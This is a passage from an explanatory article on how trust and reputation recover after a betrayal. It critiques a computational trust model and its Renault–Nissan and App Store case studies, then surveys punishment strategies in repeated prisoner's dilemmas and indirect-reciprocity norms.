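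Reputation damage does not permanently limit trust in either version. *Trust Dynamics* describes the damage as creating "permanent limits on trust recovery", but also gives it a half-life of about 23 periods. In its example, a violation reduces trust from 0.50 to 0.30 and raises damage to 0.40, and trust then rises no higher than 0.60 even after 50 periods of cooperation. That limit would be correct if the damage never faded. With full cooperation and the documented rate of fading, trust would reach about 0.87 by then.

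A ceiling prevents a full recovery only if trust was above the ceiling before the violation. In the example, trust was 0.50 before the violation, so a partner who reaches a ceiling of 0.60 has won back more than they lost.

The ceiling lasts only if the damage never fades or the partner keeps renewing it. With typical values, a partner who commits one full violation every 20 periods eventually faces a ceiling that never rises above 0.58. The documentation reports a similar effect in a benchmark of simulated agents. An agent that chose its level of cooperation at random averaged 47.7% and ended with trust of 7.1%, while one that always cooperated at 55% ended with trust of 98.7%. *Trust Dynamics* attributes the difference to consistency, not to the higher average. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two, but the random agent must often have cooperated less than expected, which damaged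 its reputation again each time.

Coopetition-Gym's *trust dilemma*, which describes one of the simulated games in the project's software, gives a third rule. Trust grows by 0.10 × s × (1 − T). Reputation damage doesn't slow this growth, but the program caps trust at 1 − R. In the worked example, trust would drop immediately to 0.40 and then rise with the ceiling, returning to 0.9 after about 59 periods. Trust falls further at first than under the other two rules, but it recovers faster than under the documentation's equation.

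### What would speed up recovery?

The two main versions also imply different advice for a partner who wants to regain trust. The table shows how many good periods the partner in the worked example needs to bring trust back to 0.9.

| | 2025 paper | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical values | 23 | 71 |
| Trust builds twice as fast | 13 | 65 |
| Reputation damage fades twice as fast | 20 | 42 |

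If a damaged reputation only slows the return of trust, making good behaviour more convincing brings trust back much sooner. If it puts a ceiling on trust, more convincing behaviour makes little difference, and the partner mostly has to wait for the memory to fade. The difference is like that between someone who needs more evidence of reform and someone who has enough but still holds the past against the offender.

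An experiment could distinguish the two versions before trust settles. Under the paper's equation, trust rises as soon as the partner reforms, whereas under the documentation's it keeps falling for several periods if the violation has left it above the ceiling. In Abramov and colleagues' trust game, students' transfers jumped as soon as they had seen the partner behave well again, which fits a brake better than a ceiling. But transfers had already fallen sharply while the partner was cheating, so they may have been below any ceiling by then. In the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, people whom the partner had lied to responded much less to each good return. They may have had a low ceiling, or they may only have needed more evidence.

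### What 78,125 simulations found

Pant and Yu tested the model by giving each of seven parameters five possible values and simulating every combination, 78,125 in all. They report these results, among others:

| Measure | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery ratio after 35 cooperative periods | 0.788 | 1.112 | 1.171 |
| Periods until "50% recovery" | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| Erosion rate divided by building rate | 1.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
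| Trust loss with high dependency, relative to low | 1.170 | 1.273 | 1.368 |

The recovery ratio compares trust after the violation with its level before. The ratio was 1.055 or more in at least three quarters of the combinations, so trust usually ended up higher than before the violation. Pant and Yu define a ratio above 1 as complete recovery, yet they describe these results as "consistent incomplete recovery".

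They also write that trust recovers to at most 54% after severe violations, but the lowest ratio in the table is 78.8%. Elsewhere, they describe combinations that often reach only 60–80% recovery after 100 periods. These figures cannot all refer to the same measure in the same simulations. The introduction mentions a search over 150 combinations, so the 54% may come from an earlier round of tests. Either way, it should not be quoted as the result of the large sweep.

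Recovery was incomplete in the sense that trust would have been higher without the violation. *Trust Dynamics* reports a median recovery of 111%, estimates that trust would otherwise have reached about 98%, and calls the difference permanent damage of about 9%. The two percentages seem to use different scales, since 111% is a share of the earlier level and 98% appears to be a share of the maximum. They fit together if trust was about 0.80 before the violation, because it would then have recovered to 0.89, nine points below 0.98. That gap would continue to shrink as the damage faded.

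Trust cannot exceed 1, so any simulation that reached a ratio of 1.11 must have had trust of 0.90 or lower before the violation. A partnership with complete trust before the violation could not have a ratio above 1, even if trust recovered fully.

The recovery times are harder to interpret. Pant and Yu define "50% recovery" as a return to half of the original trust level, but with typical values, a single violation never lowers trust below 55% of that level. Either the simulated violation must have lasted several periods, or the figures must measure the time taken to regain half of the lost trust. In the worked example, regaining half of the loss takes 10 periods with the paper's equation and 42 with the documentation's. If the figures do measure this, a median of 8 periods and a maximum of 24 look more like slowed recovery than a real ceiling on trust.

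Two of the four rows in the table are not findings about how trust behaves. The "negativity ratio" is the erosion rate divided by the building rate, and Pant and Yu chose both. They tested erosion rates from 0.15 to 0.45 and building rates from 0.05 to 0.15, so the ratio had to range from 1 to 9, with a median of 3, regardless of the model's results. They nevertheless present it as evidence that negativity bias emerges robustly and matches research by Slovic and by Rozin and Royzman. That research supports no such general ratio.

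The effect of dependency is also an input. The comparison used observers with dependencies of 0.8 and 0.2, so the typical ratio had to be (1 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 1.273, which is the reported median.

The simulations could still show whether reputation damage limits recovery, but the published analysis has a problem. Pant and Yu report correlations with the recovery ratio of 0.817 for the building rate, −0.817 for the erosion rate and 0.276 for the fading of reputation damage. Because the study varied every parameter independently, the squares of these correlations cannot add up to more than 1. They add up to 1.41, so at least one of the correlations must be wrong. The same analysis gives a correlation of zero for the severity of reputation damage, the parameter that determines how far a violation lowers the ceiling. If that figure is right, it is evidence that the ceiling did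 not matter much in these simulations.

### The Renault–Nissan alliance

Pant and Yu also applied the model to the alliance between the carmakers Renault and Nissan. Renault bought 36.8% of Nissan in 1999, when Nissan was close to bankruptcy, and sent its executive Carlos Ghosn to help turn it around. The companies then shared car platforms and purchasing for many years. In November 2018, prosecutors in Tokyo arrested Ghosn over alleged financial misconduct, and the companies' relationship entered a crisis.

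No one had measured how much the companies trusted each other, so the researchers estimated the model's parameters from business histories and news coverage. For example, they set the fading rate at 2% a quarter because journalists still described the 2018 crisis as a constraint on the alliance in 2025. They also set how cooperative the companies were in each phase, with behaviour three units below expectations for the four quarters of the crisis and 1.2 to 1.5 units above expectations for years afterwards.

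In the simulation, trust fell from 1.0 to 0.15 during the crisis and rose to 0.45 after 23 quarters of renewed cooperation. It returned to 45% of its pre-violation level, regaining 35% of the trust that was lost. With the same values, the paper's equation gives about 0.47 and the documentation's equation gives about 0.27, so the case study appears to use the paper's equation, which has no real cap. In a graph of the results, Pant and Yu draw another ceiling, 1 − 0.6 × R, which cannot fall below 0.4 however badly a partner behaves.

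Trust was still recovering when the paper's simulation ended, although the paper interprets the result as evidence that trust cannot fully recover. If both companies kept cooperating at the same level, trust in the model would reach 0.95, a nearly complete recovery, after about 43 more quarters, or roughly eleven years.

The researchers gave the simulation 49 out of 60 points for how well it matched the alliance's history. Many of these points were easy to earn:

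- Fifteen points were for trust rising in cooperative phases and falling in the crisis. The equations guarantee this once the researchers have labelled the phases.
- Five were for trust eroding at least 1.5 times as fast as it built, although the chosen erosion rate was already three times the building rate.
- Five were for reputation damage above 0.3, which a single full violation produces.
- Five were for trust failing to regain 90% of its earlier level.

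The last of these gives the model credit for incomplete recovery, even though no measurement showed that recovery was incomplete. The chosen parameters also came partly from accounts that described the damage as lasting, so the simulation could hardly be an independent test of whether the damage lasted.

*Trust Dynamics* reports the same score of 49 out of 60 for a noticeably different version of the case. That version uses 26 yearly steps instead of 80 quarterly ones, starts with trust at 0.30 instead of 0.50, divides the history into different phases and awards up to 12 points per phase. If two different set-ups can earn the same score, the score is weak evidence of which equations or parameters are right.

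Pant and Yu acknowledge several of these limits. They write that the score does not measure predictive accuracy, that the model explains past events but did not predict them, and that one case cannot establish a general pattern. Their quarterly timeline is also approximate, since 80 quarters cover 20 years, not the roughly 25 they describe.

Company histories are also difficult to use as evidence of a ceiling. In 2023, Renault agreed to reduce its stake in Nissan from 43% to 15%. The companies may now cooperate less because they trust each other less, or because a looser partnership suits them better. To identify a ceiling, a researcher would need to measure trust separately from cooperation and check that the original dispute was over.

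### The revised ceiling

A 2026 sequel on reciprocity, *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, changes the equation again. Trust still grows in proportion to its distance from the ceiling, but good behaviour can no longer reduce it:

T rises by 0.10 × s × max(0, ceiling − T)

In the worked example, this removes the strange decline after the partner reforms. Trust stays at 0.63 for 16 good periods, until enough damage has faded for the ceiling to rise above that level. Trust still takes 71 periods to return to 0.9, and the recovery ratio after 35 periods is 0.81, almost the same as with the documentation's equation.

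The sequel also repeats the claim that trust recovers to at most 54% of its original level. Yet in the accompanying illustration, a violation reduces trust from 0.80 to 0.56, which is 70% of the original level before any recovery.

For a case study of Apple's App Store, the sequel replaces the ceiling of 1 − R with a more flexible one:

ceiling = the smaller of Tmax and 1 − θ × R

Tmax is the highest trust possible with a clean record, so it limits even partners who have never done anything wrong. θ sets how much past violations lower the ceiling, from no effect at 0 to their full original effect at 1. With θ at 0.6, as in the graph of Renault and Nissan, and Tmax at 1, the partner in the worked example regains 0.9 after 54 periods instead of 71. The extra parameters let the model fit more cases but make a ceiling harder to test, because almost any level of recovery fits some choice of θ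 and Tmax.

The App Store study covers relations between Apple and app developers from 2008 to 2024, including the 2020 dispute in which Apple removed the game Fortnite after its maker, Epic Games, introduced its own payment system. The model earned 43 of 51 points for matching this history. Cooperation partly recovered after 2021, when Apple reduced its commission for small developers, but relations with large developers remained strained. A damaged reputation could explain the continued strain, but large developers may also have still been unhappy with Apple's terms, in which case the cause of the conflict had never gone away.

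### Can cooperation recover under a ceiling?

One test in the sequel measures forgiveness, or whether cooperation returns to its earlier level after a single defection. Each simulated agent remembers its partner's last k actions, and the model passes if cooperation recovers within 2k periods. The model passed in 13,728 of 15,625 parameter combinations (87.9%), above the target of 80%.

This result is compatible with a ceiling on trust, because the test measures cooperation rather than trust. An agent may cooperate as much as before while trusting its partner less, as many people did in the experiments by Lount and colleagues.

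The time limit also increases with the agent's memory. Agents that remember one action must recover within 2 periods, while those that remember 20 have 40 periods. An agent that needs 30 periods therefore passes if it remembers 20 actions but fails if it remembers 10. The pass rate measures how often agents recovered quickly relative to their memory, not how many periods they took.

The way agents judge their partners also makes forgiveness easier. They compare each action with the average of the partner's last k actions, so a violation lowers the standard for what comes next. In one of the sequel's examples, a software platform scores 18 for stability in each of four quarters, drops to 8 and then returns to 17. After the drop, a developer with a memory of four quarters expects 15.5. The platform's 17 is below its old level but above this average, so the equation produces a favourable response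 straight away.

*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* nevertheless describes the developer's response as negative at first. The quality of the developer's work falls from 14 to 6. Three quarters after the violation, it has recovered only to 10, or 71% of its earlier level. The sequel attributes the remaining gap to lasting damage to trust. In a model with both a moving standard and a trust ceiling, the moving standard makes a reformed partner look better than usual, but the ceiling keeps the observer from giving them full credit for it.

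## How long should cooperation be withheld after a defection?

If players can see each other's moves, withholding cooperation for two or three rounds is usually enough to make cheating unprofitable. Deterrence rarely requires permanent punishment, which does a lot of harm when the defection was a mistake. When moves are hard to observe, punishment has to last longer, and players may have to carry it out even though nobody cheated.

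The injured player partly chooses how long recovery takes. They may expect the partner to cooperate again but still defect for a while, so that cheating leaves the partner no better off. A player may also withhold cooperation because they have learned from the defection that the partner is likely to cheat again, but the calculations below leave out this reason.

### What follows one mistaken defection

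Suppose two players have been cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, and player A then defects by mistake. What happens next depends on the strategy that both of them use:

- **Grim trigger:** cooperate until either player defects, then defect forever.
- **Tit for tat:** cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move.
- **Generous tit for tat:** do the same, but after a defection by the partner, cooperate anyway with probability g.
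- **Win-stay, lose-shift:** cooperate if both players made the same move in the last round, and otherwise defect.
- **Contrite tit for tat:** play tit for tat, but after defecting without provocation, accept one retaliation without hitting back.

In the table, C means cooperate and D means defect, and A's move is listed first. The only mistake happens in round 1. The last column gives the two players' combined loss in points compared with uninterrupted cooperation.

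| Both players use | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD | 1, then 4 in every round |
| Tit for tat | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | 1 in every round |
| Generous tit for tat (one possible course) | DC | CD | DC | CC | CC | 3 on average, if g = 1/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC | 5 |
| Contrite tit for tat | DC | CD | CC | CC | CC | 2 |

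With grim trigger, cooperation never returns. With tit for tat, the players take turns retaliating until one of them makes another mistake. If each move goes wrong 1% of the time, that takes about 50 rounds on average, and the second mistake is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, show that errors, however rare, reduce tit for tat's long-run average to 2.25 points a round with these payoffs, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

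Generous tit for tat ends the feud because in each round one player has just suffered a defection and forgives it with probability g. Both players cooperate again after 1/g rounds on average. With these payoffs, the standard value of g is 1/3, so the average wait is three rounds. Cooperation has a one-in-three chance of returning in the first round after the mistake and a 30% chance of taking more than three rounds.

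The last two strategies restore cooperation equally fast but divide the loss differently. With win-stay, lose-shift, A earns 5 points and then 1, the same total as from two rounds of mutual cooperation, while B earns only 1 point instead of 6. With contrite tit for tat, A compensates B by cooperating while B retaliates, so each player earns 5 points over the two rounds.

Contrite tit for tat fails if a player misreads a move. Suppose A wrongly believes that B has defected. A retaliates, and B sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn. A treats this as a new offence, and the players take turns defecting as in tit for tat, each convinced of being in the right. With win-stay, lose-shift, after the same misunderstanding, A defects alone for one round, both defect in the next, and then both cooperate again.

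A strategy that works well against itself may still do badly against others. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, reports that grim trigger came 7th of 14 entries in his first computer tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, where it was the worst of the 39 strategies that never defected first. Many opponents defected occasionally to test whether they could exploit the other player, and they had no way to detect in advance that grim trigger would then defect for the rest of the game. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, added random errors to the second tournament and found that generous and contrite tit for tat did well, but win-stay, lose-shift did not.

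### The shortest punishment that deters cheating

Cheating on a cooperative partner gains a player 2 points, and each round of mutual defection afterwards costs 2. Suppose both players defect for k rounds before returning to cooperation. Let d be the weight that the player gives to the next round compared with the present one, which is lower if the player is impatient or the game may end soon. Cheating doesn't pay if

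2 × (d + d² + … + d^k) ≥ 2

or, more simply, if d + d² + … + d^k is at least 1.

With d = 0.9, one round of punishment gives 0.9, just short of the 1 needed to deter defection, and two rounds give 1.71. With d = 0.6, two rounds give 0.96 and three give 1.18. Two rounds are enough whenever d is at least 0.62, and three whenever it is at least 0.55. Deterrence requires permanent punishment only when d is exactly 0.5, and no punishment of this kind works below that. Grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation between players who are slightly too impatient for a short punishment to deter them, but only over a very narrow range of d.

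The more a player gains by cheating, the longer the punishment must last. In the figures below, that gain varies, while d stays at 0.9 and the loss from mutual defection stays at 2 points a round.

| One-off gain from cheating | Rounds of mutual defection needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 |
| 5 points | 4 |
| 10 points | 8 |
| 16 points | 21 |
| 18 points | Permanent |
| More than 18 points | No length is enough |

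The length of punishment needed to deter cheating depends on how much the cheater gains, not on how much the victim loses. A short punishment is enough to deter a betrayal that ruins the victim but earns the cheater little, although the victim may have good reasons to stay away longer. Permanent punishment makes sense as a deterrent mainly when one betrayal could earn the cheater almost as much as the rest of the relationship is worth.

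### Punishment when nobody has cheated

These calculations assume that players can see a defection when it happens. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a case where they cannot. Their model describes a cartel, a group of firms that limit their output to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not how much the others produce. If the price falls, a firm may have secretly produced more than its share, or demand may have been weak.

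The firms agree on a trigger price. While the price stays above it, they restrict output. When it falls below, they produce as much as they would without a cartel for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again. A firm that cheats earns more immediately but makes such a breakdown more likely. In equilibrium, the trigger price and the length of the breakdown make these two effects balance exactly, so no firm gains by cheating.

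Breakdowns still happen because demand is sometimes low. Every firm knows that the others have kept to the agreement, yet they all stop cooperating, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices. Cooperation collapses and later returns in full, but trust, meaning what the firms expect of one another, never falls. An observer who measured trust only by cooperation would wrongly conclude that a firm had broken the agreement and that trust had later recovered.

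Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices. In each week of cooperation, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger, which starts a ten-week breakdown. The firms therefore cooperate for 40 weeks at a time on average and spend a fifth of all weeks punishing each other, although none of them has cheated. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight industry in the 1880s, which Green and Porter regard as presumptive evidence that the industry worked this way.

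The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma if players see only a shared signal of what happened. Suppose the signal looks bad with probability q when both cooperate and with probability p when one of them cheats. A bad signal starts k rounds of mutual defection. With Axelrod's payoffs, this deters cheating if

d × (1 − d^k) × (p − 2q) ≥ 1 − d

False alarms weaken deterrence in two ways. Cheating raises the risk of punishment only from q to p, and accidental punishments make the relationship less valuable, so a cheater has less to lose. If d is 0.9, q is 5% and p is 50%, the punishment must last four rounds instead of two. The players then spend a sixth of their time punishing each other even though neither cheats. If cheating raised the chance of a bad signal only to 15%, even permanent punishment would not deter cheating.

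It may be better to overlook weak evidence of cheating and react strongly to clear evidence than to use shorter punishments with a more sensitive trigger. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti worked out the best scheme for Green and Porter's setting in 1986. According to a summary by Pearce, quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), responding mildly to a wider range of signals is generally less efficient than responding severely to a narrower one, because the wider range is worse at distinguishing good behaviour from bad.

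### How people respond when moves can fail

People also tend to wait for clearer evidence. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money at a Harvard laboratory. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so games averaged about eight rounds. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the group.

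In the main groups, the computer reversed each move with a probability of 1/8. Of two comparison groups with the largest benefit, one had an error rate of 1/16 and the other had no errors. The computer told players when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's, so they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was accidental or deliberate.

Fudenberg and colleagues distinguished leniency from forgiveness. A lenient player keeps cooperating after the partner's first defection, while a forgiving player stops but later tries cooperating again. The figures below are from the last four games each person played.

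| Benefit divided by cost | Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Still cooperated after the first defection | Cooperated again after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

The leniency figures cover cases where both players had cooperated until the previous round, so the baseline is 100%. The paper reports leniency in the first group as 29% in one place and 17% in another, but both figures are much lower than those for the other groups. Always defecting was the only equilibrium in the first group's game, so cooperation could not be sustained and withholding it permanently was reasonable.

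People were much more patient when a defection might have been an accident. In the games with the largest benefit, 66% to 77% overlooked a first defection under those conditions, compared with 42% when it had to be deliberate. Many participants said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. People who gave more money to a stranger in a separate task were no more lenient, which suggests that people were lenient mostly for strategic reasons rather than out of kindness.

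The forgiveness figures are rates per round. A 32% chance of relenting each round would mean that cooperation resumes after about three rounds on average, as in generous tit for tat, but this assumes that all punishers are equally likely to relent. The figures also include rounds in which the partner was still defecting, so they don't measure recovery after good behaviour, unlike the rates from experiments with scripted partners.

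Fudenberg and colleagues fitted a mixture of 20 strategies to people's choices to estimate how many used each one. When the benefit of cooperation was four times its cost and the error rate was 1/8, they estimated that 20% of people defected only after two defections in a row, and then only until the partner cooperated again. Another 12% also waited for two defections but punished for two rounds. About 23% always defected. Almost nobody used win-stay, lose-shift or a fixed two-round punishment after every defection, although a fixed punishment is the simplest way to apply the formula for deterrence.

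Waiting for a second defection before punishing makes sense with this much noise. A partner who always intends to cooperate will seem to defect in one round out of eight, but twice in a row only one time in 64. Players who react to every defection will punish such a partner for accidents.

Many people were lenient but not forgiving. When the benefit was only twice the cost, an estimated 53% of players used strategies that end in permanent defection, and most of them waited for two or three rounds with a defection before giving up. This share may be too high, because the analysis counted any punishment longer than two rounds as permanent. Games lasted only about eight rounds, so they offered little chance to see whether someone would have relented after ten rounds of punishment.

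Waiting to retaliate earned more points when cooperation was valuable. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how each strategy would have scored against the mix of strategies that people used. When the benefit of cooperating was four times its cost, waiting for two defections earned 29.7 points a game, compared with 29.0 for tit for tat, 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for always defecting. Much of grim trigger's shortfall came from ending cooperation with willing partners after accidental defections.

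Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in 2016, according to FORRT's catalogue of replications. Losing a round of mutual cooperation cost players at most 20 cents, so the stakes were small, as in the other laboratory games.

### How much forgiveness can a cheater exploit?

A cheater who knows that a partner always overlooks one defection can defect in every other round. With Axelrod's payoffs, the cheater earns 5 and 3 in turn, an average of 4, while the partner earns 0 and 3, an average of 1.5. Fudenberg and colleagues found that waiting for two defections before retaliating was not an equilibrium strategy in any of their games, because if everyone used it, someone could do better by cheating.

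Few of their participants took advantage of this. With the largest benefit and an error rate of 1/8, the best exploitative strategy they considered would have earned only 0.2% more than the best cooperative one, so players were unlikely to discover it by experience. When the benefit was twice the cost, the advantage was more than 5%. Leniency may be less safe in a longer relationship because a partner has more time to learn how much cheating goes unpunished.

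Generous tit for tat limits the problem by making forgiveness uncertain. Suppose a player defects once on a partner who forgives with probability g, and then goes back to cooperating. The player gains 2 points immediately. In the next round, the partner retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the player earns 0 instead of 3. Cheating doesn't pay if

3d × (1 − g) ≥ 2, or g ≤ 1 − 2/(3d)

A player who values the future as much as the present has d = 1, which gives the standard limit of 1/3, while a less patient player needs a stricter partner.

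| Weight on the next round (d) | Highest safe chance of forgiveness | Average wait after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3 rounds |
| 0.9 | 26% | 3.9 rounds |
| 0.8 | 17% | 6 rounds |
| 0.67 | 0% | No return without another mistake |

The last row is the limit for ordinary tit for tat, and it agrees with a general condition that Axelrod gives. Forgiving more often speeds recovery from honest mistakes but leads to more deliberate defections. At d = 0.9, a partner who forgives half of all defections is too generous, even though cooperation would then return after two rounds on average.

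Predictable forgiveness is safe as long as cheating earns less than cooperating. If everyone knows that punishment lasts exactly two rounds, a player who cheats each time cooperation returns earns 5, 1 and 1, an average of 2.33, which is less than the 3 per round from steady cooperation. If punishment lasts only one round, the same player earns 5 and 1, an average of 3, and loses nothing by cheating. Any impatience then makes cheating worthwhile, so win-stay, lose-shift, which punishes for only one round, gives too little protection with these payoffs.

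### Why not call off the punishment?

Two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter cheating at d = 0.9, but only if the players carry them out. Once the punishment is due, both would earn 3 points a round instead of 1 by skipping it and cooperating. If they can talk, they have good reason to agree to do so. But a player who expects this agreement will cheat, since the cheating will go unpunished. Game theorists call a punishment renegotiation-proof if the players would not jointly prefer to cancel it.

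Green and Porter also ask why firms that know nobody cheated don't simply ignore a low price. They answer that everyone understands cheating would then become profitable. This explains why the firms want the rule, and during a price war no single firm gains by restricting its output while the others don't. Neither point explains why the firms wouldn't all agree to end a price war early. Green and Porter think the rule would probably require an explicit agreement, and firms that can meet to set it up can presumably meet to suspend it. The players in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues couldn't communicate, so their behaviour doesn't show how serious this problem is.

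Victims have no reason to waive a punishment that benefits them. In contrite tit for tat, the offender cooperates for one round while the victim defects. The victim earns 5 points in that round, compared with 3 if they waived the punishment. The offender loses 3 points, compared with 2 in a round of mutual defection, so one round is enough to deter cheating if d is at least two-thirds. The offender also has a reason to accept the punishment if d is above one-third. Refusing for one round would earn them 1 point instead of 0, but they would lose more by delaying the return to cooperation.

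This kind of penance restores full cooperation in the second round after the offence, sooner than two rounds of mutual defection would, and the players lose less in total. But it works only if both players agree about who was at fault, because after a misunderstanding each waits for the other to make amends.

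## Can a bad reputation be cleared when others are watching?

If everyone in a group shares the same opinion of each member, one good act can clear a bad reputation. Recovery takes longer, and may fail, when people judge for themselves and sometimes misread what they see. Online, offenders can also start over under a new name, so how much a bad record hurts them depends on how people treat strangers.

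Most of the theory concerns indirect reciprocity, in which people help those whom others judge good. In the standard model, two members of a group meet at random each round. One of them, the donor, can give up some payoff to provide the other with a larger one. Onlookers then label the donor good or bad, and later donors use that label to decide whether to help that person. The donor doesn't rely on anything the recipient does next, so these models describe how reputation recovers, which is not quite the same as how trust recovers.

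### What a person with a bad name must do

The simplest rule for judging others is image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998. Onlookers think well of anyone who helps and badly of anyone who refuses, so a person with a bad reputation can clear it by helping anybody once. But people who refuse to help a cheat lose their own good reputation. In later models, image scoring could not keep cooperation stable once people made mistakes, as *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* notes.

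Under the standing rule, onlookers also consider the recipient's reputation. A donor who refuses to help someone with a bad reputation keeps their own good reputation, because the refusal counts as what *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls "justified punishment".

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo all start with good reputations, and Ann then refuses to help Ben. All three see everything and follow the same rule.

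| Round | Donor and recipient | With image scoring | With standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann meets Ben | Ann refuses and becomes bad | Ann refuses and becomes bad |
| 2 | Cleo meets Ann | Cleo refuses and becomes bad | Cleo refuses and stays good |
| 3 | Ben meets Cleo | Ben refuses and becomes bad | Ben helps and stays good |
| 4 | Ann meets Ben | Ann refuses and stays bad | Ann helps and becomes good |

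With image scoring, one refusal leaves all three with a bad reputation by round 3, and nobody helps again. With standing, Ann regains her good reputation as soon as she has the chance to help.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that work this well. Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, count 4,096 possible rules, which combine 256 ways of judging a donor with 16 ways of deciding whom to help. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight that keep cooperation stable when everyone shares the same opinions, which researchers call the "leading eight" and number L1 to L8.

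Under all eight, the main way to clear a bad name is to help one person who has a good name. They differ over what happens when the other person has a bad name too.

| Rule | A bad person helps a bad person | A bad person refuses a bad person | A good person helps a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Becomes good | Stays bad | Stays good |
| L2, Consistent Standing | Becomes good | Stays bad | Becomes bad |
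| L3, Simple Standing | Becomes good | Becomes good | Stays good |
| L4 | Stays bad | Becomes good | Stays good |
| L5 | Becomes good | Becomes good | Becomes bad |
| L6, Stern Judging | Stays bad | Becomes good | Becomes bad |
| L7, Staying | Stays bad | Stays bad | Stays good |
| L8, Judging | Stays bad | Stays bad | Becomes bad |

Here one good act is enough to clear a bad reputation, whereas an observer who counted all past evidence would want many more after a long bad record. Cheating still leaves people worse off on average. Someone with a bad reputation is as likely to be a recipient next as a donor, so on average they miss one benefit before they get the chance to help. That benefit is worth more than what they saved by refusing to help.

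A bad reputation also cannot last forever if the group's shared judgement is sometimes mistaken. With such errors, the group's long-run behaviour does not depend on the reputations people started with, according to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, a 2025 analysis of shared judgement.

### When onlookers disagree

Clearing a bad reputation in one step requires people to agree about who is good. Suppose Ann helps Ben, but Cleo mistakes this for a refusal. Cleo now thinks Ann is bad, but Ann and Ben don't. When Cleo meets Ann, she refuses to help her and believes the refusal is justified. Ann and Ben think Cleo has refused a good person, so they judge her to be bad and refuse to help her. Cleo considers herself good, so their refusals make her think they are both bad.

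Ann and Ben go on helping each other, and each time Cleo judges that one bad person has helped another. Under L1, L2, L3 or L5, this restores the donor's reputation with Cleo, and the feud can end. Under the other four rules it doesn't, and the split is permanent. Under L4 and L7, any of the three could end the split by helping someone on the other side, but the rule requires them to refuse. Under L6 and L8, even such help would not end it, because the helper would lose their good reputation on their own side.

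Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) studied the leading eight under these conditions in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. They calculated how long a disagreement lasts when one person wrongly thinks that one other is bad, assuming that everyone follows the same rule, sees every act and makes no further mistakes. Schmid (2021) gives the full proofs in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, and the figures below for a group of 50 come from her formulas.

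| Rules | Chance that the disagreement ends | Average time until it ends | In a group of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3 | Certain | Between N − 1 and N + 7 rounds | 49 to 57 rounds |
| L4, L7 | Almost certain | Roughly proportional to N | – |
| L2, L5 | Certain | Grows like N log N | – |
| L6, L8 | 1 − 1/N | N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) − N | 175 rounds (98% chance) |

In a group of N people, only one acts as donor in each round, so a group of 50 needs about 50 rounds for everyone to have one turn on average. With L1 and L3, any act of help clears the donor's name with everybody, so the disagreement usually ends at the misjudged person's next turn. With L6 and L8, the disagreement can spread before then, because the mistaken observer also thinks badly of anyone who helps the misjudged person.

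New mistakes can easily occur before an old one is cleared. If each of 50 people misreads one act in a thousand, a new mistake occurs every 20 rounds on average, but Stern Judging and Judging need 175 rounds to clear one. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, even rare mistakes prevented full cooperation under these two rules. With a 5% error rate, people who used Stern Judging thought well of half of all others, whether those others always helped or never did, while people who used Judging thought badly of everyone. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) describes how Judging splits a society into many hostile groups and produces the least cooperation of the eight rules.

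Fast recovery can also clear people who never help anyone. In the same simulations, people who used Simple Standing thought well of 90% of their own kind, but also of 31% of those who never helped, who could clear their names by refusing to help each other. With L1, the figures were 88% and 8%.

In simulations that Schmid also reports, players could copy more successful strategies, and the benefit of helping was five times the cost. Simple Standing made up less than 1% of the population over time, and players who never helped took over. Consistent Standing did best, at 89%, but it is slow to settle disagreements, and average cooperation rarely exceeded 65%.

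A later paper, *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023), shows mathematically that Simple Standing can resist invaders if errors are rare, while Stern Judging cannot, however rare they are. This is compatible with the simulation results, because in the simulations Simple Standing had to spread among people who never help. A rule may fail to do that and still resist invaders once nearly everyone uses it.

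### Remedies for disagreement

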